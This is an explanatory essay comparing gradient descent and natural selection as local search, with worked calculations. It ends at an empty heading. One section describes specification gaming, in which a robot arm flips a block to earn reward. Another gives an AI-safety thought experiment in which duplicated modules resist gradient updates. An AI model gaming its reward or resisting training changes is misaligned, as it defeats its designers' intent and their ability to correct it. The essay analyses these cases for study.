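# Gradient descent and natural selection as local search processes

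## Two searches that improve by small steps

Gradient descent and natural selection both improve a design through a long series of small changes. Engineers use gradient descent to train neural networks, which are mathematical functions with many adjustable numbers called parameters. Natural selection has shaped living organisms for billions of years without an engineer. Both processes start from an existing design, alter it slightly and build on alterations that improve some score. In both, a change that would help only after ten further changes has no advantage now.

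### Landscapes and local optima

Biologists often picture selection as a climb. In the 1930s Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, two founders of population genetics, separately proposed versions of the fitness landscape. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a surface on which each point stands for a genetic or bodily state and the height is that state's fitness, or reproductive success. Fisher's surface was smooth with one peak, while Wright's was rugged, with several peaks separated by valleys of low fitness.

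Training can be pictured the same way, with each possible setting of a network's parameters as a point and its score as the height. Machine learning usually minimizes a loss, a measure of error, so training moves downhill while evolution moves uphill. Reversing the sign of the loss makes both move uphill, and the negated loss then corresponds to fitness.

A landscape also needs a rule about which points are neighbours. For genotypes, the genetic sequences that organisms carry, the usual rule is that neighbours differ at a single position. Network parameters vary continuously, so a point's neighbours are those within a small step of it. A local search moves only to neighbours of its current point and evaluates each move by its immediate effect. *When is local search both effective and efficient?* (Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez, 2024) analyses a version that keeps moving to better neighbours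 until there are none. The point where it stops is a local optimum, which may be much worse than the best point on the landscape.

Two genes are enough to produce a poor local optimum. Suppose each gene has an old and a new variant. Fitness is 5 with both old variants, 3 or 4 with one new variant, and 8 with both new ones. Either change alone lowers fitness, so a search that starts at 5 and accepts only single improving changes stays there. A search that could change both genes at once could reach 8, so whether a point is a local optimum depends on which points count as its neighbours as well as on the fitness values. Biologists call this pattern reciprocal sign epistasis, because whether each mutation helps or harms depends on the other. Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, report that a landscape without neutral mutations can have more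 than one peak only if it contains this pattern, though the pattern does not guarantee a second peak.

### One step of stochastic gradient descent

The gradient is the list of slopes of the score, one for each parameter. Higham and Higham (2018), in *Deep Learning*, derive the method from the fact that any smooth surface looks flat from close enough. If *p* stands for all the parameters and Δ*p* for a small change to them, then

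Cost(*p* + Δ*p*) ≈ Cost(*p*) + ∇Cost(*p*) · Δ*p*

where ∇Cost(*p*) is the gradient. Among all changes of a given length, the one that points directly against the gradient makes the last term most negative. This gives the update rule

*p* → *p* − η ∇Cost(*p*)

in which η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. The approximation holds only nearby, so η has to be small. That is the sense in which gradient descent is a local search.

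Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) applies this rule with an estimated gradient. A training set may hold millions of examples, and computing the slopes over all of them before every step would take too long, so each step uses a small random batch. The computer runs the network on the batch and calculates the loss, for instance the average squared difference between the network's outputs and the right answers. It then uses a procedure called backpropagation to find the slope of the loss with respect to every parameter, and subtracts η times each slope from the matching parameter. The next step repeats this with a fresh batch.

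Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus backward from the loss through the layers of the network, as *A Selective Overview of Deep Learning* (2019) explains. For example, in a network with only two parameters, the first parameter, 3, multiplies an input of 2 to give 6, and the second, 0.5, multiplies that 6 to give an output of 3. If the right answer is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss is 2.

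The backward pass starts at the output, where the slope of the loss is 3 − 5 = −2. Multiplying this by the second parameter's input, 6, gives that parameter's slope, −12. The first parameter's slope is −2 times the second parameter's value, 0.5, times the original input, 2, which is −2. Near this point, raising either parameter reduces the error, and raising the second has six times the effect. With η = 0.01, the parameters become 3.02 and 0.62, the output rises to about 3.74 and the loss falls to about 0.79. The same method works for a network with billions of parameters because each layer reuses the result already computed for the layer after it.

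The word "descent" is slightly misleading, because a batch is a sample, and a step that lowers the loss on the batch can raise it on the full training set. Higham and Higham prefer the name "stochastic gradient" for this reason.

### One generation of selection

Natural selection changes a population without calculating slopes. New variants arise by mutation, a change in the genetic material that an organism may pass on to its offspring. Mutation is a form of blind variation, meaning that mutations arise regardless of whether they will succeed. Organisms with different genotypes survive and reproduce at different rates, and their offspring inherit the genotypes. Selection is the resulting shift toward variants whose carriers reproduce more.

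If 100 of 1,000 bacteria carry a variant and leave 1.2 descendants each on average, while the other 900 leave one each, the variant's expected share rises from 10% to 11.8% in the next generation. Over many generations, shifts of this size can spread the variant through the whole population.

Chance can undo the shift. If a single bacterium carries the variant and its number of descendants follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 1.2, it has a 30% chance of leaving none, and the variant disappears despite its advantage. Biologists call such chance changes in the frequency of variants random drift, which has more influence in small populations. Wright proposed that drift can also help a population by carrying it down into a valley, from which selection may lift it onto a higher peak.

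In sexual species, and in some others that exchange genetic material, recombination also adds variety by combining DNA from two or more parents in a new individual. A child can thus inherit two useful mutations that arose in separate lineages.

Real populations carry out different kinds of local search in different circumstances. When helpful mutations are rare and selection is strong, one variant usually takes over before the next appears. Parks and colleagues note that one can then treat the entire population as a single point moving between neighbouring genotypes, which is about as close as evolution comes to the single moving point of SGD. When mutations are frequent, many variants compete at the same time and a single point describes the population poorly. *Steepest ascent can be exponential in bounded treewidth problems* (2019) lists population structure, genetic architecture and mutation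 rate among the factors that determine which kind of search a species carries out.

### One hill, two procedures

A small example puts the two procedures on the same ground. Let a design have two parameters, *x* and *y*, and let its score be

height = 30 − *x*² − 3*y*²

The hill has one peak, of height 30, where both parameters are zero. Each search starts at *x* = 3, *y* = 1, where the height is 18.

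The slope is −2*x* in the *x* direction and −6*y* in the *y* direction, so both equal −6 at the start. This search is climbing, so it adds the gradient, where a search on a loss would subtract it. A learning rate of 0.1 changes each parameter by −0.6, to *x* = 2.4, *y* = 0.4, and the new height is 23.76. The step would have reached 25.2 if the slopes had stayed constant, but the hill flattens toward the top, which the gradient at the starting point does not measure.

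For the other search, the mutations follow a scheme that Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, apply to neural networks. They add an independent random number from a bell curve centred on zero to every parameter, a procedure that on average follows the gradient when the mutations are very small. They test one mutant at a time, whereas this round makes ten from the same parent and keeps the best. A standard deviation of 0.6 for each parameter makes the typical mutation about as long as the gradient step. Suppose the ten draws, to one decimal place, come out like this:

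| Mutant | Change in *x* | Change in *y* | New height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.3 | −0.1 | 16.68 |
| 2 | +0.4 | +0.9 | 7.61 |
| 3 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 19.16 |
| 4 | +0.9 | +0.5 | 8.04 |
| 5 | −0.3 | +0.3 | 17.64 |
| 6 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 21.24 |
| 7 | +0.1 | −1.1 | 20.36 |
| 8 | −1.0 | −0.3 | 24.53 |
| 9 | −0.6 | +0.2 | 19.92 |
| 10 | −0.5 | −0.8 | 23.63 |

Mutant 8 is the highest, so the search moves to *x* = 2.0, *y* = 0.7. It ends slightly higher than the gradient step did, mainly because it moved further (1.04 units against 0.85). A gradient step of the same length as this mutation would have reached a height of 24.68. The mutants' average height was 17.88, slightly below the parent's 18, so all of the improvement came from keeping the highest mutant and discarding the other nine.

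The procedures also measured different things. The gradient step used two slopes at one point and did not need the height of any other point. The mutation round measured no slopes, only the heights of ten new points, and it used only their ranking. If every height were a hundred times greater, mutant 8 would still win and the move would be the same, but the gradient step would be a hundred times longer unless someone reduced the learning rate.

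The close finish is not good evidence that the two searches are equally efficient in general. With two parameters, ten random draws have a good chance of including one that points roughly uphill, but that chance is far smaller in large networks, which have billions of parameters. Always keeping the best of ten is also stricter than selection in nature, where genetic drift can eliminate the best mutant.

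### When the score has no slope to follow

The SGD step above is from supervised training, where every example comes with a right answer. The loss is a known formula that compares the output with that answer, so backpropagation can start from the loss. The resulting gradient gives the direction each output should have moved, including outputs the network did not produce.

Reinforcement learning lacks this starting point. A system acts and receives a reward, which is a single number. *Machine Learning* (2025), a set of lecture notes, describes this as training a classifier without right answers, using only a black box that takes one of the classifier's outputs and returns a reward. The box might be a game, a physical robot or a program that checks whether an answer is correct, and in general it cannot be differentiated.

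Policy-gradient methods work around the obstacle by differentiating something else. The network, which in this setting goes by the name of a policy, assigns a probability to each possible output. Those probabilities depend smoothly on the parameters even when the reward does not. If π(*a*) is the probability of output *a* and *R*(*a*) its reward, then

gradient of the expected reward = average of *R*(*a*) × ∇ log π(*a*)

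where the average runs over outputs sampled from the policy. In practice the computer samples an output, observes its reward, and uses backpropagation to find the parameter change that would make that same output more probable. It then takes a step in that direction in proportion to the reward. If a checker awards 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the simplest version of the method makes each correct answer more likely and takes no step for a wrong one.

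The estimate uses the reward's value and ignores its slope, so the reward can be discontinuous, but, as *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* (2026) notes, the estimates vary a great deal from sample to sample. Reinforcement learning therefore sits between the two procedures on the hill. It has exact slopes for the probability of what the system did, but only trial results for the reward. A rewarding output that the system never samples contributes nothing directly to the update.

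### Specification gaming

A search improves the score it is given, which may differ from the result its designers wanted. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title term for behaviour that satisfies the literal wording of an objective without achieving the intended outcome. Their example is a simulated robot arm meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face. Picking up the block and placing it was difficult, and the trained arm instead flipped it over, which put the bottom face on top and earned the reward without stacking the blocks.

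Many papers on reinforcement learning use the term reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, defines it as the case where optimising an imperfect stand-in for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true one. Krakovna and colleagues place the fault in the task specification rather than the learning algorithm. A faulty specification explains why the flip could earn a reward, but not how the flip came about.

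Behaviour like this has two possible explanations. One is selection. The arm's early, partly random movements occasionally tip the block over and earn the reward, and training makes those movements more frequent, much as a drug leaves resistant bacteria to multiply. No part of the system has to represent the loophole beforehand. The other is learned planning. Training has built a network that represents possible actions and their consequences, and the network selects the flip because it predicts a high reward for it. In both explanations SGD itself has no foresight, but they differ on what the trained network computes before it acts.

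The comparison with evolution can inform that dispute only to the extent that the two searches are alike, and they can differ in four ways. First, SGD computes gradients, or slopes, while mutation works without them. Second, ordinary SGD improves one set of parameters, whereas natural selection acts on many genotypes at once. Third, recombination can combine the gains of two lineages, and a single SGD run has only one. Finally, the searches may differ in locality, which covers how far one step can reach and which valleys a search can cross.

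## The case that mutation with selection follows the gradient

Mutations are random with respect to fitness, but those that raise fitness survive more often than those that lower it, and the difference is larger where the slope is steeper. On one view, natural selection therefore follows the same slope as gradient descent, but noisily, because the average of many small, selected changes points along the gradient.

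Grimmer (2026), in *Direct From Darwin*, defends a strong form of this view, arguing that fitness gradients are "what selection implicitly and automatically computes". He traces the habit of calling evolution gradient-free to engineers, who mostly use evolutionary methods when they cannot use gradients. Biologists who study continuous traits such as height have described selection with gradients for decades.

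### One mutation at a time

Whitelam and colleagues derive the simplest version of the result for a neural network. Their search keeps a single network and decides after each mutation whether the mutant replaces its parent. Let *U* be the loss and *ε* the list of random numbers that the mutation adds to the parameters, each with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the mutation changes the loss by Δ*U*, the mutant replaces its parent with probability

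min(1, e^(−βΔ*U*))

Physicists have used this formula, the Metropolis rule, since the 1950s to simulate particles. A mutation that lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged always passes. A mutation that raises the loss passes with a probability that falls as the increase grows, and falls faster when β is larger. When a mutant fails, the parent goes into the next round unchanged.

The aim is to find the average move in one round. The approximation behind gradient descent also applies to a small mutation:

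Δ*U* ≈ *ε* · ∇*U*

A harmless mutation passes with probability 1. A harmful one passes with a probability of about 1 − β(*ε* · ∇*U*), because e^(−*a*) is close to 1 − *a* when *a* is small. If the search accepted every mutation, the average move would be zero, since each *ε* is exactly as likely as its opposite, −*ε*. The average move therefore comes entirely from the harmful mutations that the search rejects:

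average move ≈ −β × average of *ε*(*ε* · ∇*U*), with harmless mutations counted as zero

Reversing the sign of *ε* turns a harmful mutation into a helpful one but leaves *ε*(*ε* · ∇*U*) the same, because *ε* appears in it twice. Harmful mutations thus supply exactly half of the average over all mutations. That full average is σ²∇*U*, since the random numbers are independent and each has variance σ². The result is

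average move ≈ −(βσ²/2) ∇*U*

This is the gradient-descent update with a learning rate of βσ²/2. Larger mutations and stricter selection both raise the rate. In every round, each parameter also varies randomly around the average change, with variance σ².

On the earlier hill, with height = 30 − *x*² − 3*y*², the loss is the negated height, and both of its slopes equal 6 at the starting point *x* = 3, *y* = 1. With σ = 0.01 and β = 1, the learning rate is 0.00005, so the average move is −0.0003 in each parameter. The random displacement is typically 0.01, more than thirty times as large. But the average moves add up from round to round, while the random displacements partly cancel, so their total grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. If the slopes stayed constant, the two totals would be equal in size after about 1,100 rounds.

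### Accepting only harmless mutations

A stricter search accepts a mutation only if the loss does not rise. This corresponds to an infinite β, for which the approximation above fails, but there is another way to find the average. Whether a small mutation passes depends only on the part of it that lies along the gradient. That part follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the search discards the half that would raise the loss. The other half contributes an average of σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ, in the downhill direction. The parts at right angles to the gradient still average zero, so

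average move ≈ −(σ/√(2π)) × ∇*U* / |∇*U*|

where |∇*U*| is the length of the gradient. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, which makes this a normalised gradient step. The average move is equally long on steep and gentle slopes, as long as the mutations are small enough for the landscape to look flat.

Strict selection also makes more progress relative to the noise. On the hill with σ = 0.01, the average move is now −0.0028 in each parameter, and after about six rounds these moves add up to as much as the random displacement.

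### Simulations with mutations of finite size

Both formulas are exact only as the size of the mutations approaches zero, so Whitelam and colleagues also trained networks with mutations of finite size. In one experiment, they trained a network with 90 parameters to reproduce one cycle of a sine wave, once by normalised gradient descent and 1,000 times by mutation, always from the same starting parameters. They accepted a mutation only if it did not increase the network's error. Ten rounds of mutation corresponded to one small gradient step.

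Individual mutation runs scattered around the gradient-descent path, but their average stayed close to it, apart from some discrepancy in the largest parameters. The average loss fell along the same curve. Similarly, for a network with eight hidden layers and 7,489 parameters, the average of 100 mutation runs was essentially the same network that gradient descent had produced.

A third experiment set β to 1,000, which let some harmful mutations through. Individual runs then looked little like the gradient-descent path, and only the average of 1,000 runs matched it. This matters for any comparison with evolution because a lineage has only one history. With larger mutations, even the average eventually stopped matching gradient descent, although the networks could still learn with mutations somewhat larger than that.

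Whitelam and colleagues also limit the correspondence to evolutionary searches in which members of the population do not exchange information and mutations do not change a network's structure. Within those limits, the correspondence does not depend on the network's design, because the derivation uses only the loss and its slopes.

### Lande's equation

Organisms do not reproduce by the Metropolis rule. Grimmer objects that the rule's "temperature", the inverse of β, comes from physics and has no place in population genetics. Quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary continuously and usually depend on many genes, has a link to gradients that does not need it. In the 1970s the biologist Russell Lande published an equation for how selection changes the average traits of a population:

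Δ*z̄* = **G** ∇ ln *W̄*

Here *z̄* is the list of average trait values, and Δ*z̄* is its change over one generation. The selection gradient, ∇ ln *W̄*, lists the slope of the logarithm of mean fitness with respect to each average trait value. The genetic covariance matrix, **G**, measures how much each trait varies, and how much traits vary together, for heritable reasons.

Vanchurin's *Geometric framework for biological evolution* (2026) derives the equation from an identity that George Price published in 1970. The Price equation splits the change in an average trait into two terms. The first is the covariance between fitness and the trait, divided by mean fitness, and the second covers differences between parents and their offspring. If offspring resemble their parents on average, the second term is zero.

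The remaining step treats fitness as linear in the traits near the population's average. An individual's fitness is then the average fitness plus, for each trait, the slope of fitness times the individual's deviation from the average. The covariance of fitness with any one trait is therefore the sum, over all traits, of each trait's slope times its covariance with that one trait. Dividing by mean fitness turns the slopes of fitness into slopes of log fitness, which gives Lande's equation.

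Suppose that the birds in a population vary in beak depth and beak length. The heritable variance is 1.0 mm² for depth and 0.5 mm² for length, and the covariance between them is 0.5 mm², so birds with deep beaks tend to have long ones. Selection favours deeper and shorter beaks, with slopes of 0.2 per millimetre for depth and −0.1 per millimetre for length. After one generation the averages have changed by

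depth: 1.0 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.15 mm

length: 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × (−0.1) = 0.05 mm

Beaks become longer although selection favours shorter ones, because the deep-beaked birds that reproduce most also pass on long beaks. The population's log fitness still rises by about 0.2 × 0.15 − 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.025, a gain in fitness of roughly 2.5%. If the two traits varied independently, depth would increase by 0.20 mm, length would decrease by 0.05 mm, and the gain would be about 4.5%.

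The sum in the last calculation equals the heritable variance of a combination of the traits, so it cannot be negative, whatever the slopes. Within the tilted-plane approximation, selection can therefore move a population in a different direction from the gradient, but not downhill.

### Covariance as a preconditioner

In optimisation, a preconditioner is a matrix that multiplies the gradient before the step. It lengthens the step in some directions, shortens it in others, and can make one parameter change in response to the slope for another. **G** does the same to the selection gradient. A trait with a large heritable variance responds quickly, because the population contains many individuals well above and below the average, but a trait with no heritable variance does not respond, however steep its slope.

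Engineers use preconditioners to cope with uneven curvature. At *x* = 3, *y* = 1 on the hill, the slope is −6 in both *x* and *y*, although the peak is three times as far away in *x* as in *y*. A plain gradient step of any length therefore misses the peak. Newton's method divides each slope by the curvature in that direction, which is 2 in *x* and 6 in *y*, so it moves by −3 in *x* and −1 in *y*, straight to the peak. A population with three times as much variance in *x* as in *y*, and no covariance, would move in the same direction.

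*Information-geometric optimization with natural selection* (Otwinowski and LaMont, 2019) shows that selection can produce this kind of variance by itself in an infinitely large population whose traits follow a bell curve. Selection removes variance fastest in the directions where the landscape curves most sharply, because individuals far from the average lose the most fitness there. Let the hill's height be the growth rate, and let both variances start at 1. After one unit of time without mutation, the average has moved by −6/(1 + 2) = −2 in *x* and by −6/(1 + 6) = −0.86 in *y*, reaching a height of 28.9. As time passes, the total moves approach the −3 and −1 of Newton's method.

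Real populations may be much less well aligned with their landscapes. Otwinowski and LaMont point out that nothing makes random mutations match the curvature of the landscape, and that long or strong selection leaves a finite population with too few variants for the bell-curve approximation to hold. **G** is always a preconditioner, but it can slow the climb, as the covariance did in the beak example.

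Vanchurin points out that biologists have measured trait covariances extensively, but nobody has directly measured how the noise in evolutionary change is correlated. The learning algorithm that evolution most resembles would depend on both the trait covariances and the noise correlations.

### Conditions for the correspondence

A slightly more lifelike model replaces the Metropolis rule with competition between offspring. A parent leaves two offspring that differ by a mutation, and one of them becomes the next parent. The fitter offspring is more likely to win, and its chance grows with the difference in fitness. The average step again points along the gradient, provided that six conditions hold, none of which is wholly true of organisms.

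| Condition | What happens in nature | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Fitness depends only on the genome | It also depends on a changing environment and on the other organisms present | The landscape shifts while the population climbs it |
| The genome is a fixed-length list of continuous numbers | DNA consists of discrete letters, and its length can change | Only differences between neighbouring genotypes exist, and no exact gradient |
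| Mutations are equally likely in every direction | Some kinds of mutation are more common than others | The average step tilts toward the common kinds |
| Mutations are infinitely small | They are small relative to the genome but have a definite size | The search follows the slope only approximately |
| The population is one parent or two offspring | Populations are usually much larger | The same argument works only if each mutation spreads or disappears before the next arises |
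| There is no recombination | Sexual species recombine, and bacteria exchange genes | An offspring is no longer its parent plus one mutation |

A modified version of the model drops the last two conditions and allows a population of any size, with recombination, as long as genetic material eventually mixes through the whole population. Each mutation then ends up in every member or in none, and it is more likely to spread the more it raises fitness. On average, the shared genome moves along the gradient. This version still requires the first four conditions and rules out one species splitting into two.

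Perhaps the most obvious mismatch is that DNA is discrete, while a network's parameters are continuous. Grimmer gives two replies. The first is that evolution can occur in any system with inheritance, variation and differential reproduction, including one with continuous genotypes. The second is that quantitative genetics has always treated the traits of real organisms as continuous. The second reply is stronger for this comparison, though it supports a gradient in the space of traits and the genome remains discrete.

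The assumption of a fixed fitness function is harder to defend, because a trait can lose its advantage as it becomes common, for instance when predators learn to look for it. In ordinary supervised training, the loss for given parameters does not depend on what other networks do. Self-play, in which a system competes against copies of itself, resembles evolution more closely in this respect.

### From a greedy search to SGD

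Whitelam and colleagues compare mutation with gradient descent on a fixed loss, without SGD's changing batches. *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD* (Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic, 2023) includes them. It starts from a model by the population geneticists John Gillespie and Allen Orr, in which one variant takes over the population before the next appears. The corresponding algorithm tests random changes to the parameters separately and moves to the best one, without averaging them.

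They prove that if the algorithm tests all the changes on the same batch, the expected distance between its step and the SGD step for that batch shrinks to zero as the number of changes grows without limit. The proof assumes a smooth landscape, a nonzero gradient and a very small maximum step. Under those assumptions, the best point within reach lies in the direction of the gradient, and a large enough sample of changes includes one that lands close to it.

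Kucharavy and colleagues then trained an image-recognition network with 9,854 parameters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They took the training settings directly from SGD and tried only 20 random changes per step. After 800 steps, the network classified more than 60% of the digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing.

The experiment does not confirm the theorem, because 20 random changes are too few to come close to the gradient in nearly 10,000 dimensions. The paper's explanation is that a network with many spare parameters has many useful directions, so a search need not find the steepest. SGD's steps also vary widely in direction. For batches of four images, the most common angle between two possible steps was about 80 degrees. The changes that improved the network were also nearly at right angles to one another. This supports the claim that a greedy search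 can learn with SGD's settings, but it is weaker evidence that the search takes the same path as SGD.

### A common form for many algorithms

Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, makes the broadest claim. He rearranges the Price equation into a formula that covers natural selection and most learning algorithms:

Δ*θ* = **M***f* + *b* + *ξ*

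The force, *f*, is the slope of performance with respect to the parameters *θ*, and the metric, **M**, rescales it. The bias, *b*, covers changes that do not come directly from the force, such as momentum, which tends to keep some optimisers moving in their recent direction. The last term, *ξ*, is noise.

In natural selection, **M** is the covariance matrix of the traits and *f* is the slope of a straight-line fit of fitness to the traits. As the population narrows around its average, this slope approaches the ordinary gradient of fitness. In Newton's method, **M** is the inverse of the curvature matrix, and in plain gradient descent it scales every direction equally. Lande's equation and Newton's method therefore have the same form, a matrix times a slope, although Newton's method has to calculate its matrix and a population already has its covariances.

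Frank says that the formula is a way of dividing up change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore cannot be falsified, and it cannot be evidence that evolution and SGD behave alike in any particular case. It is useful for showing which parts to compare. Grimmer makes the related complaint that the formula can be used to classify an optimiser but not to determine whether any evolving population would behave like it.

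His own framework, Darwinian Lineage Simulations, is an attempt to answer that question. It describes an asexual population in which fitness does not depend on how common a type is and blind mutation adds variance μ² to every parameter each generation. The whole population changes deterministically, but its distribution soon becomes too complicated to compute, so the simulation follows one narrow sub-population, or lineage. Selection moves the lineage's average by its variance times the slope of log fitness, so the variance acts as the learning rate.

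Mutation widens the lineage in every generation. To keep it narrow, the simulation picks a smaller sub-population at random, and the random choice shifts the average. The variance of that shift has to be

noise variance = μ² − change in the lineage's variance

If μ² is 0.0001 and the learning rate stays constant, the noise variance is 0.0001. If the learning rate falls from 0.0100 to 0.0097 in one generation, the noise variance rises to 0.0004. Since a variance cannot be negative, the learning rate can grow by at most μ² per generation.

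SGD with exactly this noise added qualifies as a simulation of evolution, as long as its steps are small relative to the landscape's curvature. A fitness function that varies between generations corresponds to SGD's changing batches. Many approximations of Newton's method also qualify, with small changes to their timing. This extends the result of Kucharavy and colleagues, whose algorithm has no preconditioner.

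Adam, one of the most widely used optimisers for neural networks, has to be modified before the simulation can cover it. It keeps a running average of past gradients for momentum and a running average of their squares to scale each parameter's step. The scaling includes the newest gradient, but the simulation has to fix the shape of a sub-population before the random draw determines where it lies. Using the previous step's average of squares solves this problem.

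Momentum needs a larger change because it can carry Adam forward where the current slope is zero, but selection cannot move a lineage when its members are equally fit. Grimmer replaces the momentum term with extra variance along the direction of past gradients. The lineage then responds more strongly to any slope in that direction, and he reports an effect similar to Adam's momentum.

The framework admits so many optimisers because the modeller chooses which sub-population to follow, a choice Grimmer calls bookkeeping. Nothing makes the variance of a whole population take the shape that Newton's method or Adam would need. Recovering the evolution of the whole population requires many lineages, weighted by their fitness. Grimmer's result shows that suitable lineages within an evolving population can follow these algorithms, but not that the population as a whole does.

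### Whether symmetry guarantees the result

Critics of the correspondence argue that its central result was almost inevitable. In the simplest models, mutations are equally likely in every direction, and only the loss distinguishes one direction from another. When the mutations are also infinitely small, the loss's slope affects which ones are selected, but its curvature does not. The average move must therefore lie along the gradient.

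If that is right, almost any search that tries small random changes and favours improvements would pass the same test, and we learn little from the result about natural selection in particular. The test would also put nearly all optimisers that do not calculate curvature into one class. Engineers have good reason to distinguish among them, since Adam often trains a network much faster than plain SGD and the two can reach different solutions. The critics add that "equivalent" should mean matching in every detail, including the step size and the structure of the noise.

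Defenders of the correspondence reply that their models assume only that fitter variants are more likely to survive. They say the gradient emerges from this assumption, and that they set out to explain why. They concede that their models do not match the noise or step size of plain SGD, and claim only that mutation with selection belongs to the wider family of stochastic gradient methods. They argue that the remaining differences are no greater than those within the family, since momentum, scaling and learning-rate schedules also change the steps of optimisers used in engineering.

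The objection is strongest against models with symmetrical mutation. Even there, symmetry determines only the direction of the average move. The derivation is needed to show that the step is proportional to the slope under the Metropolis rule but has a fixed length under strict acceptance. Lande's equation does not assume symmetry, and in the beak example the average moved in a direction well away from the gradient. But the equation does assume that fitness is close to a plane, so slopes were bound to appear in the answer.

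How much the missing details matter depends on the conclusion someone wants to draw. People often use the analogy to argue that selecting for a result need not produce organisms or networks that aim at it. This argument requires only a search that keeps whatever raises the score, so the correspondence is close enough to support it. But an estimate of how quickly evolution or training would find a particular design depends on the step size and the noise, and the defenders don't claim that these match.

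## The case that the two searches differ in kind

Mutation and gradient descent agree exactly only when steps are infinitely small, and neither search takes such steps in practice. Engineers make SGD's steps as large as stable training allows, and the effect of changing a DNA letter can't be scaled down. Critics of the correspondence argue that the two searches diverge at realistic step sizes, because a gradient step of any length depends only on the slopes at its starting point, while selection depends on the fitness of the resulting mutant.

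### Two modules that must agree

A thought experiment from AI safety research shows how much this can matter. A network contains two identical modules, and a later part compares their outputs. The network passes the value on if the outputs match and produces garbage if they differ. A random mutation almost never changes both modules in the same way, so nearly every mutation that affects them ruins the output and selection removes it. This protects the modules even when a different matching pair would work better. But gradient descent changes both modules at once and by the same amount.

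A minimal version has one parameter per module, *a* and *b*:

loss = 1000(*a* − *b*)² + (*a* + *b* − 2)²

The first term penalises any difference between *a* and *b*, and the second falls as they rise together toward 1, where the loss is zero. The search starts at *a* = *b* = 0, where the loss is 4.

The slope with respect to *a* is 2000(*a* − *b*) + 2(*a* + *b* − 2). The slope with respect to *b* is the same except that the first term has the opposite sign. At the start the first term is zero, so both slopes are −4 and a gradient step raises both parameters equally, along the diagonal where the modules agree. Raising both to 0.1 lowers the loss to 3.24.

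Changing *a* alone gives a loss of 4 − 4*a* + 1001*a*², which is below 4 only if *a* is between 0 and about 0.004. The best such change, 0.002, lowers the loss by only 0.004. Raising *a* alone to 0.1 increases the loss to 13.61.

When the modules agree, the penalty adds nothing to the gradient, even though each slope measures the effect of changing one parameter while the other stays fixed. The penalty is at its minimum there, and a smooth curve is flat at its minimum, however steeply it rises on either side.

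No smooth comparison would help, however well designed. Let *C*(*x*, *y*) be the combined output when the modules produce *x* and *y*. To block the gradient completely, *C* must have zero slope in both *x* and *y* wherever the two are equal. The slope of *C*(*x*, *x*) is the sum of those two slopes, so it is also zero everywhere. The combined output is then the same whatever value the modules agree on. This proof does not cover a comparison with sudden jumps, because such a comparison has no slope for backpropagation to use.

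### The size of the mutations

The mutations in the earlier models add independent noise of standard deviation σ to every parameter, so they can also change both at once. The table gives the share of mutations that lower the loss from the starting point. In the last column, each module has 999 more parameters, whose only effect is to incur the same penalty when they don't match their counterparts.

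| σ | One parameter per module | 1,000 parameters per module |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5% | practically none |
| 0.01 | 17% | practically none |
| 0.001 | 38% | practically none |
| 0.0001 | 49% | practically none |
| 0.00001 | 50% | 0.02% |
| 0.000001 | 50% | 36% |

If mutations are small enough, half of them pass, the same share as on a plain slope with no comparison. The protection, and therefore the dispute, depends on the size of the mutations. Mutations must be much smaller to pass at this rate in large modules, because each additional pair of parameters is another chance for a mismatch.

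In *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, Whitelam (2026) says the correspondence requires the gradient's length to be much greater than σ times the landscape's largest curvature. For the duplicated modules, the gradient's length is 5.66 and the largest curvature is 4,000, so σ has to be well below 0.0014. If the penalty's factor were 1 instead of 1,000, the limit would be 1.4. Whitelam also trained a network with 241 parameters by mutation. The average loss of 480 runs followed gradient descent until the gradient's length had shrunk to roughly σ times the largest curvature. The gradient shrinks to zero at a minimum, so a search with mutations of fixed size always reaches that stage if it gets close enough.

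With 1,000 parameters per module, meeting this condition is not enough, because there are now 1,000 steep directions. Whitelam estimates the number of mutation rounds needed to match one gradient step as 2π times the ratio of the sum of all the curvatures to the largest one. Here that is about 6,300 rounds, even with the best mutation size. He presents the formula as a scaling argument, but it suggests that a difference that vanishes in the limit can still be very large in practice.

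### How the comparison slows gradient descent

Critics of the thought experiment object that gradient descent would have more difficulty than the slopes suggest. If the modules match exactly, a learning rate of 0.25 takes both parameters from 0 to 1 in a single step. If the modules differ by one millionth, the same learning rate multiplies the difference by −999 at every step, so after two steps the parameters are about 1 apart and the loss is about 1,000. Learned modules would match only approximately. The settings at which they agree would also generally form a curved surface, so a straight step would leave the surface even if it started there and went in the right direction.

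Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) prove in *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* that, under their assumptions about curvature, a gradient step lowers the loss if the learning rate is below 2 divided by the largest curvature. The limit here is 0.0005. At half that rate, the first step raises both parameters by 0.001, and each later step covers 0.1% of the remaining distance, so getting halfway takes about 690 steps. Gradient descent still changes the modules, but the comparison makes it very slow.

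The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, here 4,000 to 4. A high condition number can make training slow, but does not always do so, as Nguyen and colleagues stress. On the same landscape, a search that starts at *a* = 1.5, *b* = 0.5 reaches the minimum in one step at a learning rate of 0.00025, because its whole path lies in the steep direction.

Nguyen and colleagues study slow training because they want to release language models that resist fine-tuning (further training) on harmful data. Their method raises the condition number of the harmful objective and makes its gradient small near the released parameters. They report that the treated models resisted harmful fine-tuning while largely keeping their general abilities. This suggests that engineers can partly shield a network from gradient descent by deliberately shaping the landscape, but it does not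 show that a network would acquire such a shield in ordinary training.

### Noise from shared data

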